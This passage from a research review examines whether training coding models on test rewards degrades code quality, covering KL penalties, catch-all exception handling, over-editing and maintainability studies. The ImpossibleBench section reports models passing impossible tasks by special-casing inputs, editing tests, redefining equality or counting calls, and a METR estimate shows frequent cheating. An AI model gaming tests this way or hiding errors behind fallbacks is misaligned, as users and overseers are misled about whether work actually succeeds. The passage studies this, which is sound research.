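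Shared parameters also undermine the guarantee from the KL penalty, because the model may be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman shows this with a tiny model that writes sequences of three symbols. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model bases each symbol only on the previous one, so it can't keep the starting proportions of all nine. With β = 0.1, training put 97% of the probability on a single sequence. Other policies that the model could represent were much closer to the filtered model, but they passed less often.

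Huang and colleagues report a similar collapse in full-sized models. They trained Qwen and Phi models with five recipes, two of which included a penalty for moving away from a reference. In every case, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose and then fell abruptly late in training, as the models lost distinct ways of solving problems. The researchers also prove that a fixed penalty can fail to prevent concentration on one strategy. The proof requires that strategy to earn sufficiently more than the next best, so it applies when the pass rates differ and β is small, but not when two styles always pass equally often.

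### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

If training with test rewards changed a model only slightly, all these effects would be small. Several results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the change is limited. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) proves that each reinforcement learning step changes the policy only a little, even when β is zero, because the model learns from its own samples and reweights what it already writes. It also cites findings that the final policy stays close to the starting one. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that many weight changes are too small to register in the 16-bit numbers that store the weights.

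Even if each training step is limited to a small change, thousands of steps can add up to a large one, so it helps to look at trained models directly. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Given the same preceding text, the two versions differed most in how they chose the opening words of a response, and the difference fell sharply after that. For code, a similar pattern would mean that training mostly changes how the model starts on a problem and leaves its line-by-line habits nearly intact. But when each model writes its own response, a different opening can lead to a different plan, and so to a differently organised program.

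Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, tested the formula for the optimum on a 9-billion-parameter model. They trained it to choose the next step in two small tasks, one with 8 possible states and the other with 12. The predicted and measured changes in its choices matched fairly well, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.89. The fit required a β about three times larger than the nominal one, which means that the model had moved less than perfect training would have moved it. Their procedure also reset the reference model after every round. Repeated resets have the same effect as lowering β, so a penalty measured from a recent checkpoint restrains the model less and less over a long run.

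Other evidence shows that a model can stay close to its starting point overall and still lose some of the variety in its answers. In the theorem-proving experiment, the trained model did better than the starting model when each had up to 16 attempts at a theorem, but worse when each had hundreds. Some proofs that the starting model occasionally found had become too rare to turn up. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (*Whatever Remains Must Be True*, 2025) also trained models to prove theorems in Lean. They trained directly towards the filtered model, using a different measure of distance that penalises leaving out correct answers, and kept more of the variety.

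*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) notes that the KL-penalised optimum gives no reason to change the proportions of correct answers, yet researchers keep observing that training does change them. The departures described above may explain why. Training may also change the proportions of code styles in this way, but these studies measured mathematics, proofs and choices among steps, and none measured the readability of code before and after training.

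### Whether current recipes keep the penalty

Developers now often omit the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its openly documented family of models, says that its developers dropped the penalty "as a common practice", citing three earlier recipes. They did this to allow larger changes to the policy, and found that it did not destabilise training. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the penalty in its objective for training agents but sets β to zero, following other recent work.

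Some recipes keep the KL penalty. *S1-NexusAgent* (2026), on an agent that writes and runs code for scientific research, includes one in its GRPO objective. He et al. raised the penalty's strength from 0.02 to 0.10 because this helped preserve variety, although the increase alone was not enough. Commercial laboratories seldom publish such settings, so it is unclear how much their coding models depend on a KL penalty.

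Even where the penalty remains, it may not do what the formula describes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that common GRPO implementations estimate the KL divergence from samples in a way that biases the gradient, so training does not optimise the intended objective. When the researchers fine-tuned two models on mathematics problems, this method was stable, but an unbiased method that adds a simpler estimate to the reward gave better results. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the GRPO method may in effect measure the divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the trained one. Their result for equally rewarded answers holds in both directions, so this discrepancy alone would not favour messy code.

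Without a penalty, the size of each update and the length of training limit how far a model's style changes. GRPO clips its updates, so it stops rewarding a change in a word's probability once the change passes a set limit, but it measures that change from a recent version of the model, not the starting one. Stopping early may work about as well as a penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, in preference training, explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a chosen distance.

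## Ways of passing tests that make code worse

Test rewards lower code quality when programs with a bad habit pass more often than programs without it. Critics suspect several such habits: catching every error, adding needless checks, writing special cases for the test inputs, copying code instead of sharing it, and writing longer code. Each could plausibly help programs pass, but most published evidence only records the habit in finished models, which also went through imitation and preference training.

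### Catching every error

A program usually signals a problem by raising an exception, which stops the program unless other code catches it. The clear postage program raises one when a parcel's weight is zero or negative. This version of its `total_cost` function catches every exception and carries on:

```python
def total_cost(weights, express):
    total = 0
    for kg in weights:
        try:
            total += parcel_cost(kg, express)
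        except Exception:
            pass
    return total
```

If a clerk mistypes a weight as −2, this version leaves the parcel out of the total, so the shop ships it free and nobody finds out why.

The two versions differ only on inputs where the original stops with an error. If a hidden test includes such an input and checks for a returned value, the original fails, but the catch-all version passes if leaving out the bad parcel gives the right total. So when every test checks a returned value, catching all errors never lowers the reward and sometimes raises it. The gain may be small, because a program has to pass all its tests and the fallback answer must be exactly right.

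Some tests require an exception, so they reward code that raises errors over code that hides them. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) proposes using such tests to show a model where existing code should raise errors, since explicit errors prevent failures that are hard to diagnose later. SWE-bench also has some of these tests. One of its tasks, from the astronomy library Astropy, requires an error that names a missing attribute, so a patch that swallowed the error would fail. Whether test rewards encourage catch-all code therefore depends on the mix of tests in training.

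The best-known accusation comes from Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher. Karpathy (2025) wrote on social media that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions" and blamed whatever the laboratories do during reinforcement learning, but offered no experiment. In an interview with the podcaster Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy also complained about needless try-catch statements when models helped with nanochat, a small codebase for training a chatbot. There Karpathy attributed the models' misreading of the code to their memory of how people on the internet usually do things, which would point to imitation training rather than reinforcement learning.

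Model developers evidently know about the habit. The prompt recommended in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* forbids broad try-catch blocks and "success-shaped fallbacks", and tells the model to report errors instead of hiding them. Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, written for Claude Opus 4.5, forbids error handling for situations that cannot occur and limits validation to data from outside the program, such as user input. Neither document explains where the habit comes from.

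### Extra checks and oversized fixes

An extra input check may help a program pass a hidden test, and if no test reaches the check, the reward stays the same. But extra code can also introduce mistakes or change an output that was right. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on this trade-off in *When Models Edit Too Much*, a study of over-editing, which means changing more code than a fix requires.

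In one study, researchers took 400 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a benchmark that supplies a correct solution and tests for each problem, and planted one or two bugs in each solution. A bug might replace `<` with `<=`, shift a list index by one or flip a condition. They kept a problem only if the buggy function failed its tests. The functions average about ten lines. Fixing the bugs never requires changing more than two lines, and half the cases need only a single change, such as replacing one operator. Because the researchers planted the bugs, they know the smallest fix in advance, which is rarely true of real bugs.

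The researchers measure over-editing by counting how many names, numbers, operators and other symbols must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn the damaged function into the model's fix. They divide this count by the number of symbols in the longer of the two functions, then subtract the same figure calculated for the known fix. A fix as small as the known one scores 0, and a complete rewrite scores close to 1. They score only fixes that pass the tests, and also record any added cognitive complexity.

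Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing fixes without knowing which models had written them. Where they reached a majority view, the edit measure matched it about 95% of the time on which fix was easier to review and about 97% of the time on which was more faithful to the original. In an audit of 100 passing fixes with high scores, 79 contained needless changes, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes and four were unclear.

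In one problem, the planted bug was an off-by-one error in a boundary, and changing a single line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation, type conversion, handling of missing values and resampling of a curve. Its version also passed. Twenty models each attempted the problem five times, and among those that passed every time, the typical number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

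Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average excess edit distance was 0.195. When the researchers added an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average fell to 0.131 and the fixes added 26.6% less complexity. Edits became smaller in all 50 combinations.

The pass rate also rose, from 81.5% to 83.7%. If larger edits helped models pass these tests, discouraging them should have lowered it. Comparisons between models also suggest that larger edits did not help. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 91.8% of the functions with an excess of 0.070, while GPT-5.4 fixed 77.0% with an excess of 0.327. On tasks like these, a test reward would if anything favour small edits. However, each function came from a solution that already passed every test, so no test could require a check that the solution lacked. Training tasks with vague descriptions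 and tests of unusual inputs might well reward extra checks, and the model could then add such checks to simple repairs too.

Letting a model reason before it answered had mixed effects. Under the plain request, reasoning made edits slightly smaller for most of the models compared, but not for Claude Opus 4.7. It made GPT-5.5's fixes considerably more complex and Claude Sonnet 4.6's simpler. When the request asked models to preserve the original code, reasoning made DeepSeek V3.2's edits larger. Using a larger model did not reliably help either. In one family of Qwen models, the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

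The researchers had GPT-5.5 classify the 530 passing fixes with the largest excess, all from five leading models. About 64% added broad validation, checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task from scratch instead of repairing the existing code. More seriously, 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects without failing a test. Many fixes fit more than one category. GPT-5.5 had written some of the fixes itself, and without those the share that added validation, checks or fallbacks was 53%.

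### Training a model to make smaller edits

Zhu, Lim and Kan also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make smaller repairs. Using 4,141 damaged programs, they compared several kinds of training, including imitation of the known minimal fixes, imitation of the model's own smallest passing fixes, and preference training that favoured its smallest passing fix over its largest. In the reinforcement learning version, a fix that failed the tests received a reward of −0.2, and a passing fix received 0.1 minus its excess edit distance. A passing fix with an excess above 0.3 therefore received a lower reward than a failing one.

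The table gives results on 400 programs with kinds of bugs that were not in the model's training. The last column shows the change in the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest-style problems, to check whether training had damaged its general ability.

| Training | Bugs fixed | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of minimal fixes | 45.8% | −0.008 | 0.006 | −14.9 points |
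| Imitation of its own smallest passing fixes | 78.0% | 0.107 | 0.501 | −6.9 points |
| Preference for smaller passing fixes | 78.7% | 0.092 | 0.348 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning, tests and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 | +0.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning, tests only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 | not reported |

A model trained to imitate minimal fixes scores very well on edit size, but that score counts only the fixes that passed. The model fixed 93% of bugs of the kinds used in training but fewer new ones, so it had mostly learned to undo those particular bugs. Reinforcement learning with the edit-size signal did much better on new bugs. The preference for small edits also carried over to real Java bugs, where excess edit size fell from 0.114 to 0.060 with almost no change in the pass rate, although the 4-billion-parameter model fixed only about 7% of them.

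The last row of the table is the most useful for judging test rewards. A model trained only on whether its fixes passed made edits with nearly four times the excess of the model that was also rewarded for small edits. This supports the neglect claim, because rewarding correctness alone left much over-editing that a different reward could remove. It doesn't establish the decline claim, because the paper gives no score for the untrained model on those 400 programs. Without that score, we can't tell whether training on tests alone made the model's edits larger or smaller, or had no effect on their size.

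The paper does report an untrained score of 0.089 on another set of problems, each with a single bug, but that score isn't comparable with 0.189. The model trained with the edit-size signal scored 0.050 on the first set, and its counterpart in the single-bug experiment scored 0.024, so the two experiments aren't on the same scale.

### Special cases for the test inputs

Special-casing means writing code that checks for the test inputs instead of solving the general problem. If a test is wrongly written to require that 7 is not prime, a model can add a line that returns `False` for 7 and leave the rest of the function alone. The model has an incentive to do this because it earns the full test reward if it works. However, the model has to know or guess the inputs, which is difficult when the tests are truly hidden.

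Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often finished models exploit tests they can see. They altered tests from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench to contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version they changed one expected value, and in the "conflicting" version they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the description and not to edit the tests. Since no honest solution could pass, every pass counted as an exploit.

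GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The 76% covers four ways of cheating: special-casing, editing the tests, redefining what "equal" means, and counting calls so that the same input gives different answers. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly used special-casing, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

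When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, exploits fell almost to zero, though the models also did worse on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped the models from editing them but did not eliminate special-casing. The Amazon team adds the tests only after the model has finished, which prevents most of these exploits. Training environments that leave the tests visible would reward them.

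A strict prompt that told GPT-5 to stop and report faulty tests lowered its rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%. But the 76% figure comes from a similarly strict prompt, so wording alone does not solve the problem on larger projects. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a way to ask for human help, its rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier. The newer Claude models in the comparison cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but more capable models generally cheated more. METR (2026) gives an indirect measure of cheating by a 2026 model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes.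 METR does not treat either figure as reliable, but the gap shows that cheating was common on the tasks that most affected the estimate. The estimates do not separate special-casing from other kinds of cheating.

A milder form of special-casing appears in ordinary repairs. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes models that hard-coded constants or assumptions about one operating system when a general fix was available. In one case, the human fix was a single line that used an existing library to find the right folder on any system. A project's tests often run on only one operating system, so a hard-coded folder could pass. However, the paper lists this pattern among failures, and a patch that fails its tests gets no reward.

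The results with hidden tests show that models cheat when they have the opportunity. But none of this work varied how the models were trained, so it cannot show whether test rewards taught them to cheat.

### Copied functions and branches

Suppose the shop's checkout and its monthly accounts both use `parcel_cost`, and someone asks for a new price for fragile parcels. A model can generalise the shared function, or it can copy the function and alter the copy. Changing the shared function could break the accounts and make a regression test fail, while copying it leaves the existing code alone.

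Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gets the new price right 60% of the time by either route, and that changing the shared function breaks an old test one time in ten. The copy then passes 60% of the time and the general version 54%, a gap that comes from the regression tests. If the model can learn to pass by both routes, then by the earlier formula training can multiply the odds of copying by at most 60/54, or 1.11, so a model that copied 30% of the time would end up copying at most about 32% of the time. If it cannot improve at either route and has no KL penalty, training will push it toward copying every time.

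In the C++ projects in *Needle in the Repo*, models made such copies and passed the functional tests, but the benchmark did not compare pass rates for copying and generalising. OpenAI's recommended prompt includes an instruction to search for existing helpers before writing new ones, so duplication is apparently common enough to need one. Kadam also cites data from GitClear, a company that analyses code changes, in which the share of copied lines rose while the share of moved lines, a sign of reorganisation, fell. Kadam considers this evidence weak because it comes from industry. The data also can't isolate the effect of test rewards from the many other things that changed as programmers adopted AI tools.

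### Longer answers

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers longer, and one cause has a precise description. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced it to a detail of GRPO. The algorithm divides an answer's advantage $A_i$ by the answer's length $L_i$, counted in tokens, the pieces of text that the model generates one at a time. Each token therefore receives a push of

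$$w_i=\frac{A_i}{L_i}$$

In the earlier group of eight programs, a failing answer had an advantage of −1.29. Each token gets −0.0065 in a 200-token failure and −0.0016 in an 800-token failure, so training discourages long failures less per token than short ones. Passing answers had an advantage of +0.77, and each token of a 200-token passing answer gets four times as much encouragement as each token of an 800-token one.

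Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO and with a corrected version that doesn't divide by answer length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. With both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, and the corrected version prevented most of that growth. The researchers also found the division by length in all five open-source implementations they inspected of another algorithm, PPO.

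*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the division favours longer answers when most attempts fail and shorter ones when most succeed. It describes the effect on GRPO as fairly minor, because the pushes from good and bad answers roughly balance, but reports a stronger effect in a later algorithm, GSPO, which makes answers progressively shorter. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were longer than right ones in a small Qwen model trained with GRPO, as the mechanism predicts.

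For code, the length in the formula covers the whole response, including any reasoning the model writes before the program, so a response can grow while the program stays the same size. *ReCode* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models about changes in programming libraries, and responses grew from about 300 tokens to about 400, but those figures describe the reasoning text. Among passing answers, the formula favours shorter ones, so any effect it had on program length would discourage bloat.

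Kadam cites a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extended their own programs and wrote code 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. But Kadam knows of no study that directly measures whether longer reasoning leads to longer programs. Preference training may also make code longer, since human raters tend to favour longer answers.

### Caution as a rival explanation

The extra checks may be a sensible habit for some tasks but not others. A model that has never seen the rest of a project cannot be sure that a function's inputs are valid. The plain request in the over-editing study, "Fix and complete my function", could reasonably invite more than a one-line repair, and adding one clause to it cut the average excess by a third. Zhu, Lim and Kan conclude that the models behave as though the user had asked for robust code, and that over-editing is a default that instructions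 can change. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, the company has since replaced some of its own fixed rules, such as writing no comments by default, with reliance on the model's judgement.

Reinforcement learning on tests is unlikely to be the only cause of over-editing, because it became far more prominent after 2024 and older models over-edited too. Under the plain request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, had excess edit distances of 0.278 and 0.213, far above the 0.070 of the much newer Claude Opus 4.7. The habit could have come earlier from imitating cautious example code, or from raters who reward visible thoroughness.

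The explanations predict different kinds of defensive code. A cautious programmer who finds an invalid weight would normally raise an error, as the clear postage program does. Tests that check only returned values favour code that returns something plausible, like the version that silently drops the parcel. Counting how often the same model writes each kind before and after test-reinforced training would help to separate the explanations. The over-editing study cannot separate them, because its largest category combines validation that reports a problem with fallbacks that conceal one.

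## Forces that could keep code clean under test-only rewards

A test reward can also favour clean code without measuring it. If clean programs pass hidden tests more often than messy ones, training reinforces clean coding through the same update that can reinforce bad habits. Clean code could help the model pass tests while it is writing the code, or later, when it has to reread the code and build on it. Either way, the reward favours clean code only to the extent that it raises the pass rate.

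### Fewer mistakes in clear code

Clear code should pass tests more often because it gives fewer chances for mistakes. Raising the express surcharge, for example, takes one edit in the clear postage program and three in the muddled one, and a mistake in any of them can make a test fail.

Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, found that language models broke cleaner programs 15–30% less often when refactoring them, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. They took 5,000 Python programs of 60 to 120 lines that had solved contest problems, had the models refactor them, and reran the tests. They counted a program as cleaner if it scored 9 or more on CodeHealth, a rating from 1 to 10 that the company CodeScene computes from code smells. The difference was clearer for mid-sized open models than for stronger ones. Borg and Tornhill work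 at CodeScene. The study also compared different programs, so harder problems with messier solutions may account for part of the gap.

A cut in failures from writing clean code also matters less as models improve. A 30% cut raises a weak model's pass rate from 50% to 65%, but raises a 90% pass rate only to 93%. If the stronger model can learn to pass in both styles, training can multiply its odds of writing clean code by at most 93/90, or about 1.03.

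Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, ran a more controlled test using six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair share the same behaviour, architecture and dependencies, but one has many more rule violations according to SonarQube, a static analyser. AI agents produced the pairs by degrading a clean repository or cleaning up a messy one. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, 660 runs in all. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean versions and 92.1% on the messy ones.

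The pass rate was above 90%, which left little room for clean code to improve it, so harder tasks might give a different result. On these tasks, though, a test reward would not have favoured either version. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the analyser, so this finding runs against their employer's interest.

### Rereading and token limits

On each turn, a coding agent's model receives the conversation so far, including the files it has opened, so confusing code can add tokens on many turns. On the clean repositories, Claude used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens, and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often.

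The reduction in input tokens came mostly from tasks that spanned several modules, where the clean version used 10.7% fewer. On tasks inside one dense piece of code, the clean version used 1.8% more, because the clean-up had often spread the logic over more methods and files. On individual tasks, the clean version used anywhere from 47% fewer to 44% more.

A pass-or-fail reward doesn't reflect this extra work unless a run hits a limit. Developers cap the tokens, steps or time for each attempt, and an attempt that reaches the cap without a working solution gets 0. Shorter work raises the reward only for runs that would otherwise have hit the cap just before finishing. If 10% of runs hit the cap and a fifth of those would have passed with a 7% higher cap, clean code would raise the pass rate by 2 percentage points. A generous cap removes most of that gain.

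Token limits also favour short code over readable code. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review and repair 465 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written by other agents. With each of three language models, every extra CodeHealth point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. The size of the change did not explain this association, but the association disappeared once the researchers adjusted for file size. They interpret this as poor quality making files larger, which in turn raises token use. That is plausible, but it means that a token limit would mainly push a model toward smaller files.

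Pressure to use fewer tokens can work against human readers by discouraging comments. In one of Trivedi and Schmitt's pairs, the clean version had about 8,200 more comment lines than the messy one and used 1.2% more input tokens. After the researchers evened out the comments, the clean version used 18% fewer, partly because there was less to read. Many of the removed comments were redundant, but useful comments count toward a token limit just as much.

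### Tests that call named functions

The way hidden tests call the code forces some structure on it. A test that calls `total_cost` requires a function of that name. If the tests also called `parcel_cost`, the muddled postage program would fail until the model moved the pricing of a single parcel into its own function. Unit tests on many small functions could reward a good deal of modularity if the task description names the functions.

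This force applies only to the interface that the tests use. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) describes a benchmark in which hidden tests only run a program from the command line or call its web interface. On one problem, the `main()` function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 as the requirements expanded. The model repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of writing a shared helper, and the tests could not detect this.

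More tests of the program's smaller parts would check more of its internals, but they would also fix its design in advance. A model could then earn the reward by filling in a structure someone else chose, without learning to choose a good one.

### Habits that tests leave alone

If clean and messy code pass the tests equally often, a model that starts out writing clean code may continue to do so. However, many training recipes now omit the KL penalty that would help preserve this habit.

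Some evidence suggests that models' working habits are stable and have little to do with passing tests. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used web framework, compared models on a set of coding tasks and found that each worked the same way on easy and hard tasks. Claude Opus 5's changes, for example, were 1.65 times as wordy as the typical answer to the same task. None of the habits predicted how many tasks a model solved, but each model failed only a handful, so a small effect would have been hard to see.

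The code already in a repository may also affect how well a model's habits keep new code clean. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* (2026), a profile of the founder of HumanLayer, a company that makes tools for coding agents, Horthy argues that agents copy the patterns they find in a repository, so one poor decision makes the next more likely. HumanLayer let agents run a project with light supervision for three or four months and eventually abandoned the resulting 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code. This is one company's account, with no comparison project, and HumanLayer sells an alternative way of working. If Horthy is right, a model that starts out with tidy habits protects quality best at the beginning of a project and less once poor code has accumulated.

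### Rewards that arrive after several changes

The strongest argument that test rewards could keep code clean comes from long tasks. Suppose a model builds the postage function, then adds support for fragile parcels and later for a second country, and receives its reward only after the last change. A tangled first version makes the later changes harder, so the model can lose its reward because of a poor early design, even though no test examines the design.

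To see how strong this incentive could be, suppose that clean and messy first versions pass equally often, but that each later change passes 55% of the time on clean code and 50% of the time on messy code. With one later change, the ratio of clean to messy pass rates is 1.1. Under the earlier formula, a model that began with 70% clean code and can improve in both styles can reach at most about 72%. With two later changes that must both pass, the ratio is 1.1² = 1.21 and the limit is about 74%.

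An early advantage for messy code can easily cancel the incentive to write clean code. In the earlier example, messy code passed its first tests 60% of the time and clean code 50%. If each later change then succeeds 50% of the time on messy code and 55% on clean code, the probability of passing the first tests and two later changes is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.150 for messy code and 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.151 for clean code, so two rounds of easier maintenance only just make up for the early advantage.

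The signal is also small compared with the noise. Whether a run passes is close to a coin toss, and design shifts the odds by a few points. The difference between two observed pass rates, each from *n* runs at a true rate *p* near 50%, has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

A 5-point gain equals two standard errors when the standard error is 0.025, which requires *n* = 0.5/0.025² = 800 runs per style. Even then, the observed gap would fall below two standard errors about half the time by chance. If the reward requires both later changes to pass, the pass rates are about 30% and 25%, and the number of runs needed falls to about 580 per style, mainly because rates that low vary less by chance than rates near 50%.

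The same arithmetic applies to a training algorithm's updates, even though it doesn't run significance tests. With half the runs passing, GRPO gives each run an advantage of about +1 or −1, while the average difference between clean and messy runs is only 0.1. Over a few dozen runs, random drift in style would hide that difference. A step as large as the 8,192 programs in the Amazon team's coding stage would be enough to detect it, but each of those was a single program, not a run through several requirements. On Orlanski and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5 cost $1.51 per requirement. At that price, 1,600 runs of an average problem, with five or six requirements, would cost about $13,000. Large developers can afford this, so the incentive may be learnable if later changes do depend on design. Three recent studies bear on whether they do.

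### Building on human code or agent code

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) created CodeThread, a method that turns one benchmark task into two dependent ones. They start with a project just before a known issue was fixed and delete the bodies of the relevant functions, leaving their names and inputs in place. They then ask an agent to restore the missing code. Finally, the agent tries to fix the original issue twice, once on top of its own restored code and once on top of the human code, so the two attempts differ only in who wrote the underlying functions.

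The restored code must pass all the tests that the project passed before and fail the tests for the follow-on issue, so that the second task still needs solving. The follow-on tests are the benchmark's own, which makes the outcome close to what a reward after two dependent changes would measure.

The researchers drew 1,377 tasks in ten programming languages from four benchmarks and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, running each condition once. Because the filter removed different tasks for different models, the main comparison uses the 406 tasks that remained for all four models. The table shows the follow-on success rate on agent code minus the rate on human code, in percentage points.

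| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agent code did worse in 12 of the 16 comparisons. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2% to 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro. The FeatBench figures cover only 16 shared tasks, so one task changes them by more than 6 points. Weighted by the number of tasks, the average drop was about 5.5 points, close to the gain in the signal example. The drop was 8.2 points for refactoring and 4.1 for bug fixes.

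Patel and colleagues then looked at the 454 cases, across all the tasks, in which the two versions had different outcomes. The human code won 64% of them. They dropped cases with missing data and fitted a regression to the remaining 405 to find which features predicted the winner. An odds ratio of 1 means that a feature doesn't help predict the winner.

The usual measures of maintainability were mostly poor predictors. For the first piece of code, the odds ratios for cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and lines of code all lay between 0.92 and 1.03. A better predictor (odds ratio 1.83) was whether the agent's first piece handled bad inputs or errors differently from the human one. For example, an agent might add a check that raises an error, or return a default value where the human code would stop. The other significant predictors were a larger follow-on edit on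 the agent's code (1.88) and easier tasks (1.42). Together, the features explained only a small part of the variation.

The evidence linking error handling to failure is also incomplete. In only about a fifth of the cases it examined, a language model judged that the difference in error handling had persisted into the second step and directly related to the failing test. Most of the failures have no identified cause. The experiment also provides little evidence about architecture, because the researchers had already fixed the names and inputs of the functions the agent filled in.

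Even so, the main predictor is a difference in behaviour rather than style. Two functions can pass the same tests but handle a missing value differently. The later tests expose the difference because they come from a project that was built on the human version. Some of the agent's versions may have been just as reasonable, but a reward based on those tests would count them as failures.

### Inherited test failures

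Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, asked whether agents are hindered by inherited messy code or by inherited bugs. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes each, from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts each later change twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. The researchers replayed the developers' changes to check that the tests remained consistent, and dropped the few tests that a later change deliberately made obsolete.

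Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each ran with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for a total of 1,996 paired attempts at later changes. The agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code, and the gap was in the same direction for all ten combinations of system and model. When the earlier tests also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points, with success falling from 33.6% to 19.6%. On the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance alone doesn't explain the later gap.

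Most of the trouble came from earlier failures. In 1,349 of the 1,996 cases, the agent started from its own earlier code, which already failed at least one earlier test. Only 1.9% of those attempts ended with every test passing, compared with 23.7% when the same tasks started from the developers' code. The agent also repeated earlier mistakes in new code. In one project, Claude Code had to add a function that reads a patch from a text string. Its function lost the line endings when it split the text, and it failed the hidden tests. When Claude Code was next asked to make a related part of the program accept strings, it copied the same faulty logic and failed again.

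In the remaining 647 cases, the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, and the disadvantage disappeared. The researchers excluded tasks that the earlier changes had already solved and tasks they could not check, which left 619 cases. On the new task and the earlier tests together, the agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). On the new task alone, they did 1.1 points worse on their own code (interval −3.8 to +1.6), so a small disadvantage remains possible.

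Pan and colleagues also tested six properties of the agent's earlier change, including its size, its complexity and how many other parts of the program it affected. None predicted when the agent's code would hinder the next task. Simpler changes were associated with the agent succeeding with its own code where it had failed with the developers' code, but the analysis rests on 53 such cases, and the researchers call it exploratory.

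The result seems to conflict with CodeThread, where the inherited code always passed the existing tests and agent code still did worse. Differences in set-up could explain this. CodeThread's follow-on tasks concern the functions that the agent has just rewritten, while 55 of SWE-Maintain's 200 later changes do not depend on the earlier ones. SWE-Maintain's projects are also small, typically about 1,700 lines, and a typical developer change touches 17 lines in one file. Poor structure has little chance to cause problems over three changes of that size.

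About 26% of the inherited failures involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, which shows how far tests can enforce an interface. It also means some code failed because it did not match the developers' choices. The researchers checked this by looking only at cases where the inherited code ran but gave wrong results, and agents still solved the new task 4.4 points less often.

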